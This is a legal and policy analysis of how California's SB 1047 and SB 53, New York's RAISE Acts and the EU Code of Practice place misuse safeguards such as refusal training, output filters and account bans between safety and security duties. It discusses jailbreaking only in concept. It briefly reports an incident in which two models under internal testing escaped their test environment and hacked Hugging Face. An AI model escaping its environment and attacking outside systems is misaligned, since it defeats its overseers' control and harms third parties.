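# Safety and security obligations in frontier AI laws and codes: where misuse safeguards are placed and who enforces them

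## The texts compared, and what safety, security and misuse mean

Frontier AI laws set duties for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California's legislature passed one such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The European Commission has also published a code of practice that sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act.

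These instruments centre on a written plan in which a company explains how it will keep its models from contributing to a disaster. Some of them pair the words "safety" and "security". SB 1047 required a "safety and security protocol", and the European code has a "Safety and Security" chapter. The two words refer to different jobs, and the measures that stop people from using a model to do harm could belong to either.

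### Models, weights and misuse safeguards

Frontier models are the largest and most powerful AI models of their day. Nobody can reliably measure how powerful a model will be before it exists, so legislators use the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also limits the definition to models trained on a broad data set and designed for general output that people can adapt to many tasks. A program that only plays chess would fall outside the law, however much computation went into it.

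A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further. The version of SB 1047 reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) listed "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse" among the changes that people can make to a finished model.

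A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops people from using a model to do harm. Refusal training trains a model to decline harmful requests, such as questions about how to grow a dangerous pathogen. An output filter is a second program that reads every answer the model writes and blocks harmful ones, such as working malware, before they reach the user. A company might also notice that one customer is producing phishing emails by the thousand and close the account. Developers sometimes stage access as well, opening a new model to vetted customers before the general public.

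Refusal training changes the model's weights, while filters and account bans run on the developer's servers. Someone who steals the weights can therefore run the model without the filters or bans, and can train it to stop refusing.

### Why misuse falls between safety and security

Safety means preventing harm that a model causes or enables, and security means protecting a model and its infrastructure from adversaries. These definitions follow ordinary usage because the American texts define neither word on its own, even where they define compounds such as "safety and security protocol" or "critical safety incident".

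In this usage, a safety failure harms people outside the company and can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a model might give a hospital bad advice or act in ways that nobody asked for. A security failure involves an attacker, and the first victim is the developer, who loses control of something valuable. Misuse harms outsiders, as a safety failure does, but a hostile person causes it, as in a security failure.

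A pharmacy's safeguards are similarly hard to classify. Correct labels on the bottles are a matter of safety, and the stockroom alarm is a matter of security. Checking whether a prescription is forged fits neither category neatly. The check is aimed at a person with bad intentions, which the labels do nothing about, but that person comes in through the front door during opening hours, so the alarm has nothing to detect. Much AI misuse is similar, in that the person has an ordinary account, pays the monthly fee, and then breaks the terms of use. Whether that counts as "unauthorized" use depends on the statutory wording, which differs between the texts.

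Misuse is also only part of safety. SB 53's opening findings refer to catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions". A malfunction occurred in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A filter designed to catch malicious customers would not have prevented this incident, because no customer was involved.

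Even careful writers can place misuse under both safety and security. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists filtering, refusal training and phased access among the safety measures in the European code. The next sentence describes the parallel security controls as preventing "unauthorized access or misuse". The overview is a plain-language summary with no legal force, but it would give little help to a company that had to file its refusal training under one heading.

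### The five texts

**SB 1047** is a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, according to the bill history in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It is included here because later drafters borrowed its vocabulary and because it went furthest in specifying what care developers must take.

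California enacted **SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in place of the vetoed bill. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy framework, according to *SB 53* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In July 2025 Wiener expanded a pending bill to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July draft still used the phrase "safety and security protocols", which appears in an analysis by the same committee. The version Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 replaced this with a "frontier AI framework". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

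In August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. California had concluded that the Hugging Face hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI published its request on 21 August and the legislative session closed on 31 August, which left little time to act on it. The session did produce two other laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system of independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still treated which companies SB 53 should cover as a question for the state to settle during implementation. SB 53 also requires the California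 Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, a duty reproduced on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

**The first RAISE Act** is a New York statute whose text lasted only a few months. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The first text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after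 it became law, which on a plain count was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment that moved this date on 27 March, so on paper the first version may have been in force for about a week.

**The amended RAISE Act**, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it is law but not yet in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register with the state and must do so by 1 January, and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

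**The EU Code**, meaning the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is a voluntary code under a binding regulation, the AI Act. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Act obliges providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code details how to do this, which the Act leaves vague. A company that signs and follows the Code gets what CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance another way. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, while Meta refused to sign.

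The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### Who and what each text covers

| Text | Type and status, December 2026 | Main dates | Models covered | Developers covered |
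|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Bill, vetoed | Passed August 2024, vetoed September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost; some fine-tuned models | Anyone who trains such a model |
| SB 53 | Statute, in force | Signed 29 September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Anyone who trains such a model; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| First RAISE Act | Statute, replaced | Signed 19 December 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost; some distilled models | Those with over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models |
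| Amended RAISE Act | Statute, not yet in effect | Signed 27 March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | As in SB 53, for models with a link to New York |
| EU Code | Voluntary code under a binding regulation | Published 10 July 2025 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Providers that sign |

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules but none of the American ones. When the Code appeared, CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the EU threshold.

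The American texts differ more in their financial tests. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act set a threshold of $100 million for the cost of the computation. A run of 10^26 operations costs that much at a dollar per 10^18 operations, so as computing gets cheaper, a developer could pass the computation threshold while staying under the cost threshold. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act replace the cost test with a revenue test that includes the company's affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a very large firm is not exempt. A start-up that spends heavily on training but earns little is still a "frontier developer" under both laws. It must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to write a framework.

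The texts also differ in how they treat models derived from other models. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first RAISE Act, covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computation cost more than $5 million. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no separate rule for distilled models. They add the computation from a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the original total, so a model could cross the threshold after its first training run.

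### Four questions for each text

Suppose a customer with an ordinary paid account persuades a chatbot to drop its refusals and give real help towards making a nerve agent. The police arrest the customer before anything leaves their home, and nobody is hurt. No one has stolen the model's weights.

A text might place the safeguard that failed, refusal training, under safety, under security, or under a general duty that does not separate the two. This placement affects which of the company's promises covered the training.

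All five texts concern harm on a very large scale, so they cover misuse involving chemical weapons and mostly do not cover everyday fraud. However, a text can require a risk plan to cover a type of misuse without requiring a report when an attempt fails.

Whether a developer has broken the law when its safeguards fail depends on what the law penalises. A law might penalise carelessness, departing from the developer's own published plan, or only failing to report an incident when required.

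Finally, someone has to enforce the obligations. Depending on the text, the company's documents go to an attorney general, a state emergency office, a financial regulator or the European Commission, but the body that receives them is not always the one that can bring a case.

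## The safety and security protocol in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both required developers to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for keeping their models from causing or enabling a "critical harm" such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. Both listed misuse among the dangers that a developer's cybersecurity had to address. They also required developers to put safeguards in place before release, a general duty that covered misuse without using the word. A measure such as refusal training could therefore fall under cybersecurity, the general duty, or both.

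### What SB 1047 required of the protocol

SB 1047 defines the safety and security protocol in section 22602(o) and lists its contents in section 22603(a)(3). The definition in the version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), has two conditions. The developer must use the protocol to manage the risks of its models and their derivatives (copies and modified versions) "across their life cycle". The protocol must also make compliance with it a condition of training, operating, possessing or giving outsiders access to the model.

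Neither condition concerns the quality of the plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Guide to SB 1047*, pointed out that a company could satisfy the definition with a document that mocked the whole exercise, provided the document bound the company to follow it. The list of contents rules that out. Under section 22603(a)(3) the protocol had to:

- (A) specify protections and procedures that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm
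- (B) state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the developer or an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them
- (C) identify a testing procedure for judging whether the model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- (D) describe how the tests assess the risks of modifications made after training
- (E) describe how the tests address the possibility that someone uses the model to make such modifications, or to build another covered model, in a dangerous way
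- (F) describe how the developer will fulfil its obligations under the act
- (G) explain how the developer will put in place the safeguards and other measures that section 22603 calls for
- (H) describe the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown
- (I) describe the procedure for changing the protocol

Items F and G matter most for misuse safeguards. Section 22603 sets out the cybersecurity and safeguards duties separately from the protocol's list of contents, but F and G require the developer to describe in detail in the protocol how it will carry them out. The protocol would therefore have had to cover refusal training, filters and account bans, as well as weight security. The list does not divide the protocol into safety and security parts, so a developer could have described its refusal training under either heading.

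Item B limits how vague those descriptions could be. An outsider can check a commitment to run a particular set of chemical-weapons prompts before each release and to hold back the release if the model answers more than a stated share of them, but not a statement like "We maintain strong safeguards against misuse."

### The first RAISE Act's definition

The first RAISE Act lists the contents of a safety and security protocol in the term's definition. Section 1420(12) of the text published by the New York State Senate defines it as a set of documented protocols that describe reasonable protections and procedures for reducing the risk of critical harm, reasonable cybersecurity protections, and, in detail, how the developer tests for unreasonable risk. The documented protocols also name senior staff responsible for compliance and enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act.

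An empty document would therefore not have counted as a protocol in New York, whereas in California it would have counted as a protocol with unlawful contents. This makes little practical difference, since the developer would have broken the law either way.

The testing requirement was more specific. The developer had to test whether the model could evade its developer's or user's control, and whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model.

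New York's definition was originally longer, with seven elements in the bill that the State Senate received in March 2025. One required the protocol to state its requirements in enough detail for the developer or a third party to check whether the developer had followed them, much like California's item B. Another required an explanation of how the developer would meet its obligations, including those on "safeguards", much like items F and G. The version that passed in June has neither, and instead requires the protocol to "enable" compliance. This is hard to interpret, because a document can describe compliance but can do little to enable it.

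A New York developer would still have had to describe its refusal training, because such training is a protection that reduces the risk of critical harm. But the description could have been general, and an outsider would have had weaker grounds to complain that it was too vague to check.

### Misuse in the cybersecurity clauses

Section 22603(a)(1) of SB 1047 requires the developer to have reasonable "administrative, technical, and physical" cybersecurity protections against "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" the model and any derivatives the developer controls. The protections must suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled and well-funded attacker, often a state, that gets into an organisation's systems and stays there.

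The matching part of New York's protocol uses most of the same words. The developer must describe protections that would reduce the risk of "unauthorized access to, or misuse of, the frontier models leading to critical harm", including by sophisticated actors.

The two clauses differ in three ways. California's directly requires the developer to have the protections, while New York's requires the developer to describe them in a protocol that it must then implement. New York's clause covers only access or misuse "leading to critical harm", a limit that California's lacks. New York also moved modifications from the cybersecurity clause to the testing element.

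### The general safeguards duty and its timing

The second place for misuse safeguards is a duty to prevent critical harm, which mentions neither security nor misuse. Section 22603(b)(3) of SB 1047 required the developer to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" to prevent its models from "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The word "enabling" covers misuse, since a model that gives a poisoner a working recipe has enabled the poisoning without causing it. Section 1421(1)(e) of the first RAISE Act requires "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the act's definition of critical harm includes harm that a model "materially enabled".

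Neither text lists what counts as an appropriate safeguard. Refusal training, filters, account bans and staged access all fit the ordinary meaning of the word. Each text also prohibits releasing a model that still poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so installing the usual safeguards may not be enough to comply.

The two duties in SB 1047 began at different times. The developer had to have the cybersecurity protections, the protocol itself and the ability to shut the model down in place before training began. Starting early makes sense for weight security, because a training run can last for months and produces partly trained weights that are worth stealing long before it ends. The safeguards had to be in place before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Using a new model inside the company, for example to write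 its software, would therefore have triggered the safeguards duty even if the model was never released to customers.

This division is not strict, because section 22603(a)(8) adds a catch-all to the duties due before training. It requires reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. If a developer planned to leave papers on nerve agents out of its training data, this clause might have required it to do so, because that safeguard has to be applied before the model is trained.

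New York's first RAISE Act made everything due before deployment, which it defines to include internal use. A company training its first frontier model could have finished the run and kept the weights for months before it needed a protocol. The March 2025 bill would have prevented this by requiring newcomers to write a protocol before training, with the cybersecurity element but without the testing elements. The version that passed has no such rule. The gap was probably narrower for established developers. A company that had already deployed one frontier model needed a protocol describing the cybersecurity of "frontier models within the large developer's control", which seems to include a newer model it had trained but not released.

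### Whether "misuse" includes a paying customer

The nerve-agent customer is jailbreaking the model, which means using prompts to get around its refusals. If "misuse" in the cybersecurity clauses includes jailbreaking (the customer reading), then refusals and filters are among the cybersecurity protections the developer must provide. If "misuse" means only what intruders and disloyal employees do (the intruder reading), then refusals and filters fall only under the general safeguards duty. No court has ruled on which reading is correct, and none is likely to, since neither text is in force.

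The best argument for the intruder reading is that SB 1047 requires "cybersecurity protections" rather than every available means of preventing misuse. The words "administrative, technical, and physical" suggest background checks, encryption and locked server rooms. Few engineers would describe training a model to decline questions about pathogens as cybersecurity.

The surrounding words support the same reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous word by the words around it, and here "misuse" appears between unauthorized access and unsafe modification, in a sentence that also mentions advanced persistent threats. SB 1047 defines such a threat as an adversary that typically seeks a lasting presence "within the information technology infrastructure of organizations". A customer typing questions into a chat window is very different from such an adversary, but the sentence introduces these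 attackers with "including", so it does not exclude others.

The timing of the duty also favours the intruder reading, at least in California. The duty begins before training, when there is no model to refuse requests and no customer to turn away, but intruders and disloyal employees are already a danger. This argument is limited because the same clause covers "post-training modifications", which cannot happen until training is over. The drafters must therefore have expected the protections to continue while the model is in use and has customers.

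The customer reading relies on the rule that every word in a statute should add meaning, but "misuse" can add meaning without covering customers. The word would be redundant if it covered only outsiders who hack into a developer's servers and run the model, since they have already gained unauthorized access. But it can also cover an employee who is allowed to use the model and uses it to design malware, which is misuse without unauthorized access. Companies' security teams routinely guard against such insiders.

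A better argument for the customer reading is SB 1047's definition of a post-training modification, which includes "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model". Those safeguards are things like refusals, so "misuse" there must include what ordinary users do. Courts usually presume that a word keeps its meaning throughout a statute, which supports reading "misuse" the same way in section 22603(a)(1), a few paragraphs later.

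Even if jailbreaking "removes" a safeguard, it is not an unsafe post-training modification under the same definition, so the cybersecurity clause does not cover it on that basis. The definition concerns "modifying the capabilities" of a model, and a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged. The next customer to ask the same question in plain words will still be refused. Fine-tuning the refusals away, by contrast, does modify the model.

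Overlap between the two duties is weak evidence on whether the cybersecurity clause covers customers who jailbreak a model. If it did, the later safeguards duty would partly repeat it, and courts prefer to avoid reading statutes that way. But SB 1047 is often repetitive. Mowshowitz found "mostly duplicative language" in its list of pre-training duties and presumed that the drafters were guarding against loopholes.

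New York's text supports the customer reading more than California's does. The timing argument doesn't apply, because every duty has the same deadline. The protocol must also describe protections against "misuse" and, in the next element of the same definition, tests of whether the model "could be misused". Those tests are about what a user could get the model to do, and it would be odd for the word to change its meaning between neighbouring elements. In a passage on human wrongdoers, the act's definition of critical harm includes whether the developer could have prevented the harm through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols", so security measures could be a remedy for misuse. The only remaining argument for the other reading is the word "cybersecurity", which New York kept.

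### What the 2024 drafts show

SB 1047's first draft separated the two jobs more clearly. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, already had a cybersecurity clause that covered "misuse" and gave as examples "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape of the model weights". Most of these involve the weights file itself, so a customer who never has the file cannot do them.

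A different clause required the developer, before release, to prevent "an individual" from being able to use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, which plainly covers the nerve-agent customer. Another clause, on whether training could begin, mentioned the risk from "an individual, or the covered model itself". This wording separates misuse from malfunction more clearly than anything in the final text.

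In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill, removing the examples of theft and escape from the cybersecurity clause and the word "individual" from the safeguards duty. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee's analysis of the bill, shows both changes in its marked-up text.

| Draft | Cybersecurity clause | Safeguards duty |
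|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, with theft and escape of weights as examples | Prevent "an individual" from using hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe post-training modifications, with no examples | Prevent the model from causing a critical harm |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | As in June, with the word "reasonable" added | Reasonable care to prevent the model from causing or materially enabling a critical harm |
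| First RAISE Act, June 2025 | Unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm | Prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm |

The committee's own explanation suggests that it was tidying the bill, not widening "misuse", when it removed the examples that had tied the word to stolen weights. The bill had used both "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms" to describe the danger, and the committee put everything in terms of causing or enabling critical harm. It removed the word "individual" along with the phrase about hazardous capabilities. The committee described its smaller wording changes as clarifications of the bill's scope and requirements, and it is unlikely to have used a clarification to make developers responsible for their customers' conduct under a cybersecurity clause. One could still argue for the wider reading, since the June safeguards duty mentioned only harm that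 a model causes, and a lawyer who wanted the bill to cover misuse might have turned to the cybersecurity clause instead.

The February draft also came closer than any other version of the bill to describing jailbreaking. It required developers to re-examine their protections and safeguards periodically to ensure that "the covered model or its users cannot remove or bypass" them. This applied to everything the developer had put in place under the section, including cybersecurity. The text that passed in August kept a yearly review but dropped this wording, which would have made the customer reading much stronger.

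### How committees, sponsors and lawyers read the clauses

California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, and they give less weight to statements by a bill's supporters. Neither kind of document settles the question here, but together they show how loosely people used the words.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, treats cybersecurity and the prevention of misuse as separate duties. It lists cybersecurity among the requirements to be met before training and repeats the examples of theft and escape that were then still in the bill. For the duty to stop individuals from using hazardous capabilities, it refers to "reasonable safeguards and other security measures". The committee was evidently willing to call misuse safeguards a kind of security, even though the bill put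 them outside the cybersecurity clause.

The same analysis reproduces the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. These list information-sharing on "attempts to circumvent safeguards", which would include jailbreaks, under safe products, and insider threats and the protection of model weights under security. The committee thought the commitments "track with" the bill's obligations. If so, the way the companies separated safety from security supports the intruder reading.

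Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, used "misuse" both ways in a summary that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes. The entry on cybersecurity begins "To block hackers and prevent misuse", and the next entry, on limiting harmful uses, has developers restricting dangerous capabilities "to prevent misuse". Wiener also applied the word to customers. He said the bill's identity checks on customers with cloud computing accounts would help prevent "dangerous misuse of AI systems by malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries".

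The summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection slightly supports the customer reading. Its list of pre-training duties refers to "protections to prevent unauthorized access, misuse, or unsafe post-training modification" and omits the word "cybersecurity", which is the strongest obstacle to including customers. But this is a one-line paraphrase, and the full text at the end of the same document still has the word.

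The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists "cybersecurity controls to prevent model theft and misuse" among the duties before training, and lists safeguards separately among the duties before release. The summary says "theft" where the bill says "unauthorized access", which suggests that its writers had intruders in mind. It still treats misuse as distinct from theft, but does not explain what misuse adds.

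Other readers mostly took the cybersecurity requirement to be about theft. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists safety testing and cybersecurity as separate precautions. In it, Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, says cybersecurity is needed because adversaries might steal a powerful system from a leading laboratory. Mowshowitz likewise summarised the cybersecurity part of the protocol as a way to prevent theft of the model.

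Two law firms that wrote about the early bill distinguished the cybersecurity clause from the safeguards duty in a similar way. Foley's *California Proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* described the safeguards duty as stopping "users" from reaching hazardous capabilities. Benesch paraphrased the cybersecurity clause as preventing "unauthorized access or use", which makes lack of permission the problem for both access and use. That wording could still cover a customer who jailbreaks the model, because a person who breaks the terms of use is arguably using the model without authorization.

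### The more likely reading

The intruder reading fits SB 1047 better. The word "cybersecurity", the fact that the obligation starts before training, and the February draft all support it, and the main evidence against it is a single phrase in a definition. The evidence is more evenly balanced for the first RAISE Act, but the customer reading may fit slightly better, because New York used "misuse" and "misused" side by side and set one deadline for everything.

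Even on the intruder reading, some misuse safeguards count as cybersecurity. If a developer closes an account for suspicious questions about toxins and the customer returns under a false name, the new account is unauthorized access because the developer has withdrawn permission. The identity checks that should have caught it are therefore cybersecurity protections in the ordinary sense. Staged access also counts, since an outsider who gets into a model reserved for vetted laboratories has bypassed an access control. Refusal training and output filters, however, act on authorized users, so on the intruder reading they fall only under the general safeguards duty.

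In both states, the general duty would have covered the nerve-agent customer whatever "misuse" meant. In California, the meaning of "misuse" would have decided when the developer's obligation began and which duty a failed refusal might breach. In New York, it would mainly have decided where in the protocol the developer had to describe its refusals and filters.

### Where the phrase came from and where it spread

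The term "safety and security protocol" was in SB 1047 when Wiener introduced it, with a definition almost identical to the final one. The drafters may have taken the pairing from the White House commitments of 2023, whose three principles were "safety, security, and trust", but the words are so common that the similarity is weak evidence.

The protocol's role changed much more than its definition. Under the February 2024 text, a developer needed a protocol only if it could not make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in the planned model. Industry groups objected that nobody could make such a finding about a model that did not yet exist. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol. The February text required developers to submit the protocol to a new state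 office but not to publish it. By August, they had to publish a redacted copy. This was one of a group of late changes that, according to Mowshowitz, largely followed suggestions from Anthropic.

After the veto of SB 1047, legislators in several states reused the term "safety and security protocol". New York's March 2025 bill adopted both the term and the cybersecurity clause, including its references to "administrative, technical, and physical" protections and "sophisticated actors". Illinois's House Bill 3506 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act) and Michigan's House Bill 4668 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act), both from 2025, would require developers of the largest models to write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol. California legislators used the term again in the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

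## The frontier AI framework that replaced the protocol

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 defined a safety and security protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The law that Newsom signed in September uses the same words to define a "frontier AI framework". The new name changed little by itself, but the amendments that introduced it also rewrote the list of what the document must contain. They removed the word "misuse" and narrowed the cybersecurity item to the protection of model weights.

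### The amendments of 5 September 2025

SB 53 kept the term "safety and security protocol" for most of the summer of 2025. The term appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that reproduces the draft for a hearing on 16 July. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records further amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September version, still uses the term. The Legislature's analysis of the 5 September version, which has the same title, lists "recasting safety and security protocols as frontier AI frameworks" among the recent amendments.

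Because these amendments were substantial and came on the Assembly floor, the bill went back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for another hearing on 11 September. In a second analysis, the committee listed the renaming among changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same entry mentions simpler disclosure requirements and lighter duties for smaller developers, but includes no separate reason for the new name. Wiener gave no reason at the hearing either, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said that he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders and Newsom's administration, and that the safety disclosures were now "streamlined and simplified".

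The most likely reason for the change is that "framework" was closer to the companies' own vocabulary. According to a finding in the July draft, AI developers had voluntarily committed to creating "safety and security protocols". In the enacted law, as reproduced by AGORA, the matching finding is that the major developers have made "frontier AI frameworks" an industry best practice. Anthropic's letter in support of the bill also refers to "safety frameworks". Wiener may also have wanted to distance the bill from SB 1047, which had used the old phrase, but the committee analyses do not mention this.

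Legislative staff seem to have treated the two names as interchangeable. In July the committee described New York's RAISE bill as requiring a safety and security protocol. In September it described the same bill, whose wording had not changed, as requiring a "safety framework". A Senate floor analysis of the 5 September amendments quotes a statement from Wiener's office that uses the old name. The statement is weak evidence of what anyone intended because it was probably out of date. It also describes companies reporting incidents to the Attorney General, which the amendments had changed.

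### The influence of the Working Group report

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, influenced the framework's content more clearly than its name. The group's leaders, from Stanford, UC Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, argued in their June 2025 report that outsiders need to know what risks a model poses, what the developer does about them, and "how the two interrelate". The enacted framework links them in the same way, with one item on assessing dangerous capabilities and the next on applying mitigations in response. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the enacted bill, and other advocacy groups wrote in a joint letter that the elements on cybersecurity and internal use "directly mirror" the report's recommendations.

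Adam Billen of Encode, another co-sponsor, told the September hearing that the final amendments brought the bill closer to the report. But the changes made after the July hearing also moved it away from the report in two ways. They removed a requirement for independent audits, which the committee said had matched the report's emphasis on outside evaluation. They also raised the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million, contrary to the report's caution against thresholds based on developer size. The higher threshold was already in the 2 September version.

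### The ten items

Under section 22757.12(a), a large frontier developer must write a framework, post it prominently on its website, and implement and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. The table compares them with the July draft as the committee amended it.

| Item | Enacted law | July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices | No equivalent |
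| 2 | Defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Thresholds, plus testing for risks that include malfunctions, misuse and evasion of control |
| 3 | Applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments | Mitigations, how the developer assesses their effectiveness, and what it will do at each threshold |
| 4 | Reviewing assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | No equivalent in the protocol, but the transparency report had to explain the decision to deploy |
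| 5 | Using third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | Much the same |
| 6 | Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures | Deciding when a modified model needs new assessments and a new report |
| 7 | Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights | Cybersecurity practices, and how the developer secures unreleased model weights |
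| 8 | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Monitoring and response, including whether the developer can shut the model down |
| 9 | Internal governance to ensure that the developer carries out these processes | No equivalent |
| 10 | Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use | Testing for such risk, with a schedule for reporting the results |

Two items in the July draft have no equivalent in the framework. One covered how the developer decides which models to leave out of the protocol, and the other covered how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments.

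The ten items do not sort measures into safety and security. The word "safety" appears only in "critical safety incidents", and "security" only as part of "cybersecurity". A developer therefore has to decide which item covers refusal training based on what the training does.

### Misuse safeguards as mitigations

Refusal training, filters, account bans and staged access belong most naturally under item 3. The law does not define "mitigation", but these measures fit the word's ordinary meaning because each makes it less likely that someone will use the model to cause a catastrophe.

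Several other items apply to the same safeguard. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can give a trained chemist real help with a nerve agent. Under item 2, the framework describes that threshold and how the developer tests for it. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer might add an output filter. Item 3 covers how the developer makes that choice, item 4 covers the review before release of whether the filter is good enough, and item 5 covers any outside testers who try to get past it.

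Item 3 does not clearly cover safeguards that a developer applies to every model. It refers to mitigations "based on the results of assessments", but a developer might train all its models to refuse weapons questions before testing any of them. The developer could still include such training in its framework, because the definition covers any documented protocol for mitigating catastrophic risks. However, it could argue that item 3 requires it to describe only the safeguards it adopts in response to test results.

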